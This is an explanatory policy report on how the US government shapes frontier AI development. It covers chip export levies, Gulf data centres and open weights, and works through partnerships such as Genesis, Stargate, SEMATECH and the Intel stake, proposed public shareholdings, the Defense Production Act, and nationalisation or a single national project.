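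It is harder to establish whether withholding chips slows China down. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American models at the start of December. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Huang's supporters can cite a three-month gap as proof that the controls have failed, while his opponents can reply that there would be no gap without the controls, or that smuggling and rented chips have kept it small. The gap alone cannot settle this, because Chinese developers also benefit from good engineering and distilling American models.

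Benchmark scores also don't measure how much a country can use its models. A developer needs a large cluster to train a model and many more chips to run it for millions of users, or to run thousands of copies that search for weaknesses in a foreign network. A country whose best model is nearly as good as a rival's could therefore still have far less capacity to run it.

The remaining premise, that a short lead is worth having, probably holds in cybersecurity. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to defenders in April 2026 before anyone else could use it, and a six-month lead gives them that long to repair software before a rival state has similar tools. The case for protecting a short lead is weaker for models used for tasks such as writing advertising copy.

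The two sides disagree mostly about how soon Huawei could supply large numbers of chips as good as American ones. Until it can, each American chip sold to China adds to the country's computing capacity. Officials might learn more about Huawei's progress from Chinese factory output than from either side's forecasts.

### What a revenue share does

A revenue share appears to align corporate and national interests, because the government gets something in return for the risk. In one quarter, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of chips, equivalent to 80,000 H200s at an assumed price of $30,000 each. If a single developer ran that many H200s at a quadrillion operations a second each, it would reach California's computing threshold for a frontier model in about two weeks.

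At Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75%, the chips cost $600 million to make and bring a gross profit of $1.8 billion. A 25% levy on revenue takes $600 million of that profit and leaves Nvidia $1.2 billion. The levy moves money from an American company to the American government, so the country gains $1.8 billion either way. The sale is good for the country if it does less than $1.8 billion of expected harm.

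Now suppose the expected harm is $3 billion. The country loses $1.2 billion on the sale, but Nvidia still makes $1.2 billion after the 25% levy, so it wants to go ahead. Making Nvidia pay for the full harm would take a levy of $3 billion, or 125% of the price. Any levy above 75% would stop the sale, provided Nvidia could not pass the cost on to the buyer. A 25% levy would not stop it at these margins. That levy would equal the harm only if the harm were $600 million, in which case the sale should go ahead.

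However, the levy can change the government's decision. Suppose officials ignore Nvidia's profit and count only the harm they expect before the next election, which is $300 million, a tenth of the total. Without a levy, they see no benefit to weigh against that harm and refuse the sale. With a levy, they collect $600 million and approve a sale that costs the country $1.2 billion. The levy could also correct too much caution. If the harm were only $500 million and officials counted all of it but still ignored Nvidia's profit, they would refuse without the levy and approve with it, and the country would gain $1.3 billion. A revenue share is therefore dangerous when officials give too little weight to distant harm.

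These calculations assume that Nvidia could not have sold the chips elsewhere. If American customers would have paid the same price, as the backlog suggests, the United States gains nothing by selling to China instead, so any harm makes the sale a mistake.

There is some evidence that officials were too willing to approve sales. Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November 2026 that it had been late to restrict chip exports to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Trump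 also phoned Huang twice while Huang was out of his job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

The levy itself probably had little to do with this. At $600 million a quarter, a full year of it would cover only about three hours of federal spending. The trade truce with Beijing and Huang's access to the president are more likely explanations. The greater danger is the precedent, because officials are supposed to weigh security under export control law, and Trump instead haggled over 15% or 20%, a price unrelated to any estimate of harm.

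PBS News reported in *Nvidia and China agreed to ‘non-public’ conditions for key technology, testimony shows* (2026) that Nvidia's top lawyer told congressional investigators the company had also accepted "non-public" conditions from Chinese regulators to win approval for an important deal. An American levy does not address such obligations, which American officials may not know exist.

### Data centres in the Gulf

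Selling to friendly states avoids some of the problems of selling to rivals. In May 2025 Trump announced a plan for a vast AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and that November the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each. American firms gain customers, cheap energy and foreign capital, and the US government keeps two rich states from turning to Chinese suppliers.

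But once the chips are installed in the Gulf, another government controls the building they are in. Washington can threaten to withhold the next shipment, which works only while the Gulf states want more chips and cannot get them elsewhere. The November 2026 rule also applies there. A data centre with 35,000 of these chips could rent only a few hundred to Chinese companies before needing a licence, but enforcing that limit requires checking who its customers are.

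### Open model weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights makes the model available in every country at once, and governments cannot use export controls to take it back. A chip sale is partly reversible because a government can block spare parts and replacements, and the chip will be out of date within a few years.

The Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the first export control on model weights, but only for closed models. It covered those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration never enforced the framework and in November 2026 repealed most of it, including the control on weights. The Commerce Department can still act against a particular closed model, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

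A ban on releasing the weights of American models would currently deny Chinese developers very little. Raschka put the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the leading closed models, and further behind them than the best Chinese open model. Under a ban, Amazon and Meta would lose customers, and developers around the world would build on Chinese models instead. The case for a ban would be stronger if an American company planned to publish a model as capable as Mythos. The company's commercial gain might be modest, while hostile states and criminals would have the model permanently.

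## Public-private partnerships and government shareholdings

In a public-private partnership, a state and a firm both supply resources to a project and share its control, risk or results. Export controls and licences let officials stop a firm from doing something, while a partnership can also give them a say in what the firm builds.

Suppose a town wants a bridge. If it pays a builder $100 million and owns the result, it has made a purchase. If it gives a company $20 million towards a bridge that the company will own and run, it has paid a subsidy. If it buys a tenth of the company's shares, it has a shareholding, but the company may never build the bridge. In a partnership, the town might supply the land and half the money, set the toll jointly with the company and split the income, so both would lose money if only half the expected traffic turned up.

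A partnership can solve a problem that neither side would solve alone. In the earlier theft example, better security for a model costs $300 million and is worth $200 million to the firm and $2 billion to the country as a whole. The firm won't buy it alone, but it gains if the state pays more than $100 million. The state also needs to check that the firm installs the protection, so it might want a share of control in addition to paying. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked security partnerships between governments and AI labs sixth in importance among their AI security priorities.

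### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, the Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. The government supplies research grants, supercomputers and scientific data. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and other help.

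Most of the companies' contribution comes from a group of 11 that pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits in October 2026. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). These pledges probably cost the companies less than their face value. If Nvidia values its contribution at customer prices and its usual gross margin of about 75% applies, it will spend roughly $250 million to provide $1 billion of products.

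Credits can also help a company win long-term customers. As part of Genesis, Microsoft promised $60 million in July, with $40 million in credit for its own cloud and AI services over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support, according to Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*. This part of Genesis is close to an ordinary sale with a generous introductory discount, because a laboratory that builds its software around Microsoft's cloud will find it awkward to leave when the credits run out.

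The research teams are closer to a real partnership, because the companies on them contribute staff and technology, share the risk that the research fails and learn from the results. The department required large teams applying for a $293 million funding round to include a private partner, and more companies than universities, national laboratories or nonprofits took part in the first 278 awards.

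By October 2026 the department had announced a first-year total of 297 projects. It had received more than 5,000 proposals, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, and funded about 6% of them. Demand for the money is strong, but it is too early to tell whether the projects have improved science. Doubling productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year, and the department would need to measure discoveries rather than projects to know whether it was on course.

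Congress may not fund the mission at the scale the mission's leaders want. Both chambers rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that it could not reach its intended scale unless Congress adopted it as its own. He also disputes reports that his office is diverting other research money to Genesis. If those reports are right, some of the public contribution is money taken from science the government was already funding.

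Genesis serves both sides where their interests already overlap, since the government wants faster science and the companies want customers. The companies' pledges cover what they will supply to scientists and do not change the decision in the release example, where a firm gains by launching a model before it is safe.

### Stargate

In January 2025 Trump announced Stargate at the White House with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. It was a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The companies and their investors were to provide the money. Trump promised to use emergency powers to help them get electricity. The city of Abilene, Texas, also gave the developer of the first site a large property tax cut.

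Stargate is therefore a private project with official help, mainly permits and a local subsidy. Under the announced terms, the federal government got no share of the computing power or profits and no say in decisions. Calling it a public-private partnership would overstate what the government contributed and received.

Even so, a permit can be worth a great deal. If a finished data centre that cost $40 billion waits a year for electricity, and its owners pay 8% a year on the money, the delay costs them $3.2 billion. A government that can prevent the delay could ask for something in return, such as stronger protection against foreign theft or computing power for public research in an emergency.

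OpenAI and its partners had named five more Stargate sites by September 2025, and part of the Abilene site was already running. ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026), which summarises a trade publication's assessment, reported that the plan faced serious risks 18 months after it was announced. Its organisers still had to show that they could turn their $500 billion plan into data centres.

### A proposed allied project

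*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a much deeper partnership, in which the United States, its allies and leading Western companies would train the largest models together. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, bases the proposal on the F-35 fighter jet project, which Lockheed Martin leads for the US government and allies such as Britain and the Netherlands help pay for. Allies that contribute more get more of the technology, can bid for more contracts and receive their aircraft sooner.

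The project would grow in five phases:

1. The governments agree on funding, partners and a site for a pilot. They promise in advance to buy the next generation of AI chips, because other customers will already have ordered the current one.
2. The project builds a computing cluster and trains a frontier model on it, with a risk assessment beforehand and tests throughout. Members use the model from a central site, or licensed organisations in each country receive a copy of the weights.
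3. If the pilot succeeds, the members buy newer chips and train a larger model. They decide every year or two whether to pay for another round.
4. Remaining private and national projects join. Chipmakers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else until it has moved on to the next generation.
5. The partnership becomes a place for monitoring under agreements with rival states such as China, which would not be members.

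Belfield stresses that governments would not ban private firms from training frontier models. But in the fourth phase, a firm that stayed outside might be unable to buy the chips to train one, so joining would not really be voluntary. Nvidia would also have to turn away most customers for its best products. To make these companies willing partners, governments would have to offer them a large share of the profits.

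The members would share costs and results much more equally than they would share control. Belfield thinks joint voting would risk deadlock, so he expects the US government to make the main decisions after consulting the others. Allies and companies could object or leave. Their threat to leave would be strongest at the start, when the project needed their money, chips and engineers, and much weaker once the project was the only buyer of new chips.

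Belfield ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely American one on seven qualities. He puts it first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resistance to misuse. He puts it second to the American one on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he doesn't claim that they settle the debate.

He acknowledges that the number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one, which would concentrate power and leave less room for different approaches. The project would also be more bureaucratic than a market, and the F-35 program is notorious for running late and over budget. He also notes that allied members could let in spies, and that proper security might require intrusive vetting and work in windowless rooms without personal phones, which would drive away some researchers and slow down the rest.

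One of Belfield's main arguments has weakened since 2024. He expected costs to become too high for almost any company to pay alone, so that governments would have to help. The four largest technology companies now expect to spend more than $720 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. The case for a joint project therefore depends more on safety than on the need for government funding.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues gives some support to the safety argument for a merger. The figures here assume that each team knows only its own capability and that skill matters as much as in the earlier table. Five firms that each consider a rival's win half as bad as a disaster face a 44% chance of disaster. Replacing them with an allied project and a Chinese one, each of which considers the other's win as bad as a disaster, lowers the chance to 33%. The states' greater fear of each other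 cancels much of the benefit of having fewer teams.

### SEMATECH

The United States has funded a partnership among competing technology firms before. In 1987 fourteen American chip companies, including Intel and IBM, founded a research consortium called SEMATECH after Japanese rivals overtook them in world sales. The Pentagon's research agency paid about $100 million a year, and the members together paid about the same. Federal support totaled more than $800 million by the time it ended in 1996.

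The members sent engineers to a shared factory in Austin, Texas, but kept their chip designs to themselves. They worked on manufacturing problems they all had, and increasingly on helping the American companies that supplied their machines. Some smaller members thought this was poor value, and three of the fourteen had left by 1993.

American firms regained the lead in world chip sales at about that time, and SEMATECH's supporters gave it some of the credit. Other changes also helped, including a trade agreement with Japan, the success of Intel's processors and South Korean competition that hurt Japanese makers of memory chips. Sales figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

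The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members of the Sematech consortium with other American chip firms. They estimated that membership reduced the companies' total research spending by about $300 million a year. This suggests that Sematech saved its members from paying separately for the same experiments, but not that it led them to do more research, which was one aim of the subsidy.

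The finding also makes the subsidy harder to justify. If members saved $300 million a year, they had good reason to pay the government's $100 million share themselves, and they did keep SEMATECH going after federal money ended. The best counterargument is that public money may have been needed to bring rivals together at the start, since each company might otherwise have waited for the others to pay for research that it could then copy.

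SEMATECH's members cooperated on problems outside what each saw as its main competitive advantage. For AI developers, protection against theft and testing for dangerous abilities are good candidates for similar work. Training the best model is the core of their business, so SEMATECH's example is less encouraging for the later phases of Belfield's plan.

### The Intel stake

A government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9% of Intel, the largest American company that both designs and manufactures advanced chips. It had already promised Intel this money, $5.7 billion in factory grants and $3.2 billion through a programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon.

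The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It received the right to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if the company no longer owned at least 51% of its manufacturing business. Using that right would dilute the other shareholders, which gives Intel a reason to keep its factories. The government wants Intel to keep them because most advanced chips are made in Taiwan.

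In other respects the deal reduced the state's influence. The government dropped its right under the original grant terms to reclaim $2.2 billion of earlier grants or to share in certain profits. It traded some conditions on Intel's conduct for shares that would rise in value if the company did well for any reason.

By January 2026 Intel's shares were trading at more than twice the $20.47 the government had paid, a paper gain of over $8.9 billion. This was a good return for taxpayers, but it doesn't show that American chipmaking had become more secure, because investors could have been expecting Washington to steer customers to a company it partly owned.

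It is hard to judge whether the US government's stake in Intel influenced Nvidia's decision to invest in the company. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel shares. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had played no part in the deal, and the two companies had commercial reasons to work together. But Nvidia needs government licences to sell its best chips to China, and investing in a company partly owned by the government could help it keep the government's goodwill.

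### Proposals for public stakes in AI firms

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of making Americans "a partnership in this revolution", though he was describing a shareholding. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing critic of the industry, also supported public ownership of shares but wanted to go further than the plan under discussion.

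OpenAI reportedly discussed donating between 1% and 5% of its shares to start a "Public Wealth Fund" that would share AI profits with citizens without using taxpayers' money. The talks with White House officials had gone on for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) cites a July Financial Times report that Sam Altman had suggested that each of the leading AI companies give 5%. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks as early.

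Tech Times wrote in June that Anthropic was "sitting it out". The reports from June and July describe talks and suggestions, but no agreement to transfer shares. Neither the White House Accord of September nor Anthropic's November listing gave the public a stake.

Altman has argued that a public stake is the best way to share the gains from AI. Giving the government shares could also win OpenAI political protection. According to *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026), OpenAI wanted to ease political pressure over the risks of its models and the distribution of profits. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI firms may be looking for insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. If the gift led OpenAI to expect a government rescue, the company could become less careful.

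Trump said of the public that a stake "would make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). Five per cent of a company worth $1.4 trillion is $70 billion, or about $205 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund kept the shares and paid out 4% of their value a year, each person would receive about $8 annually. OpenAI is losing money, so for now the fund would have to sell shares to pay even that. Stakes in several companies would bring in more, and AI profits may grow enormously, but a 5% stake is far too small to make up for a lost job.

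If OpenAI created new shares to donate to the government, every existing owner's stake would shrink by a twentieth. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, would bear about a quarter of the cost. Its stake would fall from 26% to 24.7%, a loss of about $18 billion if the company is worth $1.4 trillion.

### Profits, votes and vetoes

What a public stake does for the national interest depends on the rights attached to it.

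| Type of share | What the state gets | Effect on an early release |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting share | A part of the profits | None |
| Ordinary voting share | A part of the profits and a vote | Little, if others control the company |
| Golden share | Special powers, such as a veto or a board seat | Can stop it, if the veto covers releases |

Giving the state a share of profits does not change the firm's choice. In the release example, the firm expects a net gain of $1 billion from launching early. If the state owns 5%, private shareholders still gain $950 million, so they still want to launch. The same is true at 50%. The government's cut of Nvidia's sales to China has a similar weakness, because it takes part of the gain but leaves the harm unchanged.

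A government with 5% of the vote would have little influence at OpenAI or Anthropic, because the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the general vote. But it would hold enough shares to sue, on the public's behalf, directors who failed to balance profit against the public benefit. It would often lose, because courts tend to defer to directors.

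The U.S. government already has a golden share in U.S. Steel, which it received in June 2025 when it allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy the company. The share pays no dividend, but it lets the president appoint a director and block certain decisions, including moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after officials threatened to use these powers.

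A golden share in an AI company could include a veto over model releases. The veto would work much like a licensing requirement for one firm, except that officials could decide each case as they liked unless the share's terms set a standard and allowed an appeal. China holds golden shares in some of its technology companies.

### The state as shareholder and regulator

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) points out that a government has a conflict of interest if it both owns part of an AI company and regulates it. A strict rule might protect the public but lower the value of the government's shares. How much this matters depends on the size of the stake and on what officials care about.

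In the release example, early release brings the firm an expected net gain of $1 billion and costs everyone else an expected $9 billion. A state that owns 5% of the firm gains $50 million. If it counts all the public harm, it loses about $9 billion overall, so it should block the release. Officials would favor release only if they valued each dollar in the fund more than 180 times as much as they valued avoiding a dollar of public harm.

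But a refusal could lower the company's market value by far more than the profit from one model, because investors would expect more refusals. If the shares of a $1.4 trillion company fell by 10%, a 5% stake would lose $7 billion. Officials would then let the release go ahead even if they weighed a dollar in the fund only about 1.3 times as heavily as a dollar of harm.

Officials are most likely to do this when the fund's losses are visible and the harm is uncertain and far away. Suppose the danger in the release example is spread evenly over five years and an election is one year away. Officials who look no further than the election count only a fifth of the expected harm, or $1.8 billion. The fund's $50 million share of the profit still wouldn't sway them, but a $7 billion fall in its value would. The pressure would be greater if the fund sent voters a cheque every year, because they would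 notice a smaller cheque but not that a disaster had been avoided.

The US government already has, in effect, a stake in every profitable American company, because it taxes corporate profits at 21%. A 5% shareholding would entitle it to 5% of what remains after tax, which increases its financial interest by less than a fifth. The shareholding would have a larger effect on which companies the government wants to succeed. If a customer leaves OpenAI for an equally profitable American rival, tax revenue stays about the same, but a fund that owns only OpenAI shares loses money. The government would then have a financial reason to treat OpenAI's competitors harshly. Altman's idea of taking 5% of every leading company would reduce this bias, but the government would still profit from protecting those companies from newcomers.

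Tobacco, another dangerous industry, offers some evidence on how governments regulate companies they own wholly or in part. Japan's finance ministry holds about a third of Japan Tobacco and also oversees the tobacco trade. Japan introduced national limits on smoking in restaurants only in 2020, and the limits exempt many small restaurants. Thailand's government owns its cigarette maker outright, yet Thailand became the first Asian country to require plain packaging, under rules from its health ministry. Two countries cannot prove a general rule, but Thailand shows that a state can strictly regulate a company it owns. It may have helped that the ministry writing the health rules did not collect the company's profits.

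A public fund could go further by gradually selling its AI shares and buying diversified investments around the world. Alaska's oil fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, invests this way, so the dividend does not depend on how any one oil company performs. An AI fund that did the same would keep the value of the donated shares but lose most of its reason to protect the donors. The firms might then be less willing to donate if they wanted protection in return.

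## Nationalisation and a single government project

Nationalisation is the transfer of a private firm or its assets to state ownership. A government can also take over many of a firm's decisions without buying it. For example, a city that wants more say over a private bus company could order it to carry hospital staff first during a flood. It could also set the fares, approve the timetable and station an inspector in the depot. It could hire the company and its rivals to run a single city service under one director, or buy the company outright. The US government has similar options with a frontier AI developer.

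| Form of control | What the state gains | What the firm keeps | Position in US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory order | Priority over other customers, or use of a product on the state's terms | Ownership, management and payment | Priority orders are routine, but forced changes to a model are untested |
| Soft nationalisation | A growing say over testing, release, customers and security | Ownership and profits | Depends on each separate power |
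| Single project | Decisions on what to train and who may use it | Ownership, and fees as a contractor | Lawful by agreement if Congress pays, but doubtful by force |
| Nationalisation | Ownership, control and profits | Compensation | Needs authority from Congress |

### Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts still in force. Title I covers compulsory orders, Title III lets the government pay firms to expand production, and Title VII contains general powers, including one to arrange voluntary agreements among companies. President Biden used Title VII in 2023 to make developers report on their largest models, in an executive order that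 Trump later revoked. Hegseth's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 probably concerned Title I, which is far more coercive than Title VII.

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government's legal position depends on what it demands. The mildest demand is that a company serve the government first. If a bank and the army both want a cloud company's last free cluster, a priority order requires the company to give it to the army. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software.

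Title I also lets the president force a firm to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on conditions he considers necessary. Officials used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but have rarely used it since. If the Pentagon demanded the existing Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions, it could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it doesn't sell such a service to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording slightly favours the government.

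An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend, because the retrained model looks like a new product and Commerce Department rules normally let a firm reject an order for something it does not supply. When the FBI tried in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones, one judge refused to compel the company, though the FBI was relying on a much weaker law. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts regard a developer's training choices as expression.

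Under the US Defense Production Act, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence before controlling its distribution on the civilian market. A finished model is hardly scarce, because its owner can copy it, but the chips needed to run it are scarce. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes that control over computing power might let the government prevent large training runs outside its own project without owning any company, though she adds that this use of the Act is open to dispute.

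Most of the Act's powers expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them. A stopgap spending law signed in September set that date, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The powers have lapsed before, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A House bill that passed committee 41 to 0 would renew them for five years but limit Title I to declared emergencies. The president declares national emergencies himself, so he could often meet that condition.

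Presidents of both parties have used the Defense Production Act for purposes well beyond wartime supply. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls it a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention. In September 2026 Trump said that the Act and other existing laws already let him rein in AI threats, but experts warned that nobody had tested such powers on frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Rozenshtein suggests that a credible threat may be enough to change a firm's behaviour, although Hegseth's threat did not change Anthropic's.

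### Soft nationalisation

In soft nationalisation, a government gains control of a firm by accumulating many separate powers over it, without taking ownership. A lab might first have to report its training runs, then submit its models for testing, then accept officials in its offices and ask permission to serve foreign customers. No single step looks like a takeover, but officials may eventually make the main decisions at a company that shareholders still own.

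An article in the Cairo Review predicts that US government control of frontier AI will grow in three stages. The government would first learn more about models through reports and tests, then require its permission for some training runs and releases. Finally, labs would develop classified models and reserve computing power for the state. The article predicts outright nationalisation only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs. The process could speed up after any of four events: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a Chinese breakthrough.

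Much of what happened in 2026, including early government testing and the June restriction on Fable 5, fits the first two stages. But government control did not grow steadily. A court struck down several of the government's measures against Anthropic, and the White House cut its proposed review period from 90 days to 30.

Governments have a financial reason to restrict AI companies rather than buy them. If new restrictions lower the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 10%, its shareholders lose $150 billion, and the government usually owes them nothing because courts treat a regulation as a taking of property only in extreme cases. Officials may therefore keep adding restrictions even where buying the company, or leaving it alone, would be better for the country.

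Control without full ownership can also last much longer than planned. In September 2008 the US government took charge of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two failing mortgage companies, under a law passed that July. A federal agency took over the powers of their boards and shareholders, and still held them in 2025.

### What the law allows and what a lab would cost

In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened supplies for the Korean War. In June the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no power to do so. Congress had not authorised the seizure, and it had rejected a similar power when it wrote the labour law of 1947. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he acts against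 its will.

In 1952 the Defense Production Act contained a power to requisition property, but Truman's lawyers called its procedures too slow. Congress let that power expire the following year, so a president could not use it to seize an AI company now.

Congress could pass a law to nationalise a lab, but the Fifth Amendment would require "just compensation", which usually means market value. Anthropic's offering price in November 2026 valued it at $1.5 trillion, about 1.7 times the $901 billion that Congress authorised for national defence in fiscal 2026. In February, Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described it as a $380 billion company, so the price of buying it roughly quadrupled in nine months.

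The comparison with defence spending overstates the net cost of the purchase, because the government would own a valuable company afterwards. But the company could lose much of its value, because the government cannot force researchers to stay, Anthropic rents much of its computing power, and a leading model earns money for only a short time.

Even if the government bought Anthropic's shares on the stock market, it would still need a new law to take control, because the founders would keep their majority of the general vote. OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors. Google's AI lab is part of a much larger business, which the government would have to split or buy whole.

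### Proposals for a single project

A single project would bring the leading labs' researchers and computing power into one programme under government direction. Most versions are purely American, unlike the allied partnership that Belfield proposed. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would start one by 2027 or 2028. In chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, *The Project*, he expects the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

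The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar recommendation in November 2024. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that it called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all intellectual work. The commission proposed giving AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and the highest priority rating for their supplies under the Defense Production Act, rather than nationalising them.

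### Security against theft

Aschenbrenner argues that private labs cannot resist an all-out espionage campaign without government involvement. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the stronger claim that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. There is no public proof of this for every lab, but the general worry is well founded. A RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that, without government help, labs may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights.

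Labs can get that help without merging. Suppose four labs each have a 10% chance of losing a frontier model to spies in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses a model is 34%. If government protection cuts each lab's risk to 3%, that chance falls to 11%. Merging the four into one equally protected project cuts it to 3%, if spies do not concentrate their efforts on the one remaining target. On these numbers, about three-quarters of the improvement comes from better protection and a quarter from the merger.

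*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, asks which difficult step the United States could prevent China from copying. Software that helps a model plan and use tools would be hard to keep from China, because a startup with a few engineers can build it in a few months. If the difficult step is obtaining enough chips, export controls may matter more than secrecy. Supporters of a single project can answer that stealing a model's weights lets a thief skip the expensive training run, although the thief still needs chips to use the model.

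### Racing at home and abroad

A merger would remove the pressure on each lab to release a model before its American rivals do. A licensing law that bound every lab could have the same effect, but officials would have to catch firms that broke it.

Neither measure would end the race with China, and a national project might speed it up. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued in 2024 that centralising Western development would reduce racing among Western labs but could lead China to accelerate. They were unsure which effect would be larger. The Cairo Review argues that if Beijing concludes that American labs are part of a national security programme, it has more reason to bring its own labs closer to the state.

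Supporters reply that China is already competing. They can add that a government running its country's only frontier project can promise a rival to slow down, and keep that promise without policing private firms. This is an advantage if both governments want an agreement and can check each other's compliance. Without an agreement, hostility between the two states could cancel much of the benefit of having fewer teams, as in the earlier race calculation.

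*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares a US national project with continued private development under light regulation. It uses "lock-in" to mean a harmful order that becomes permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

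These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to build the means to halt frontier AI worldwide, and they consider both courses unacceptably dangerous. Their ratings suggest that centralisation mainly reduces the danger from criminals and terrorists, while increasing the danger from governments.

### Democratic control and concentrated power

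In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Ackerman (2026) argues that a handful of oligarchs should not control a technology he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. He cites an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Ackerman notes that the public cannot see inside the labs, so it cannot tell whether such warnings are honest or meant to make the product sound powerful. Compulsory disclosure would address that particular problem more cheaply than nationalisation.

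Ackerman also says that the 50-casualty threshold in Anthropic's draft bill would permit a model to kill or injure up to 50 people. This misreads the draft. The threshold applies to the government's power to block a model and does not make smaller harms lawful.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Unlike the minority stakes under discussion with OpenAI, a 50% stake could give the government effective control if the shares carried votes.

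Public ownership gives control to whoever runs the government, and they may not use it for the public. Hadshar and Davidson considered concentrated power the best reason to oppose a single project. Suppose a president wants a frontier model to help him spy on political opponents. If there are several independent labs, he needs one to agree and any others he asked to keep quiet. With a single project, he needs only the agreement of its director, whom he may have appointed. Advanced AI makes this more dangerous because it could do work that previously required many officials, any of whom might have refused.

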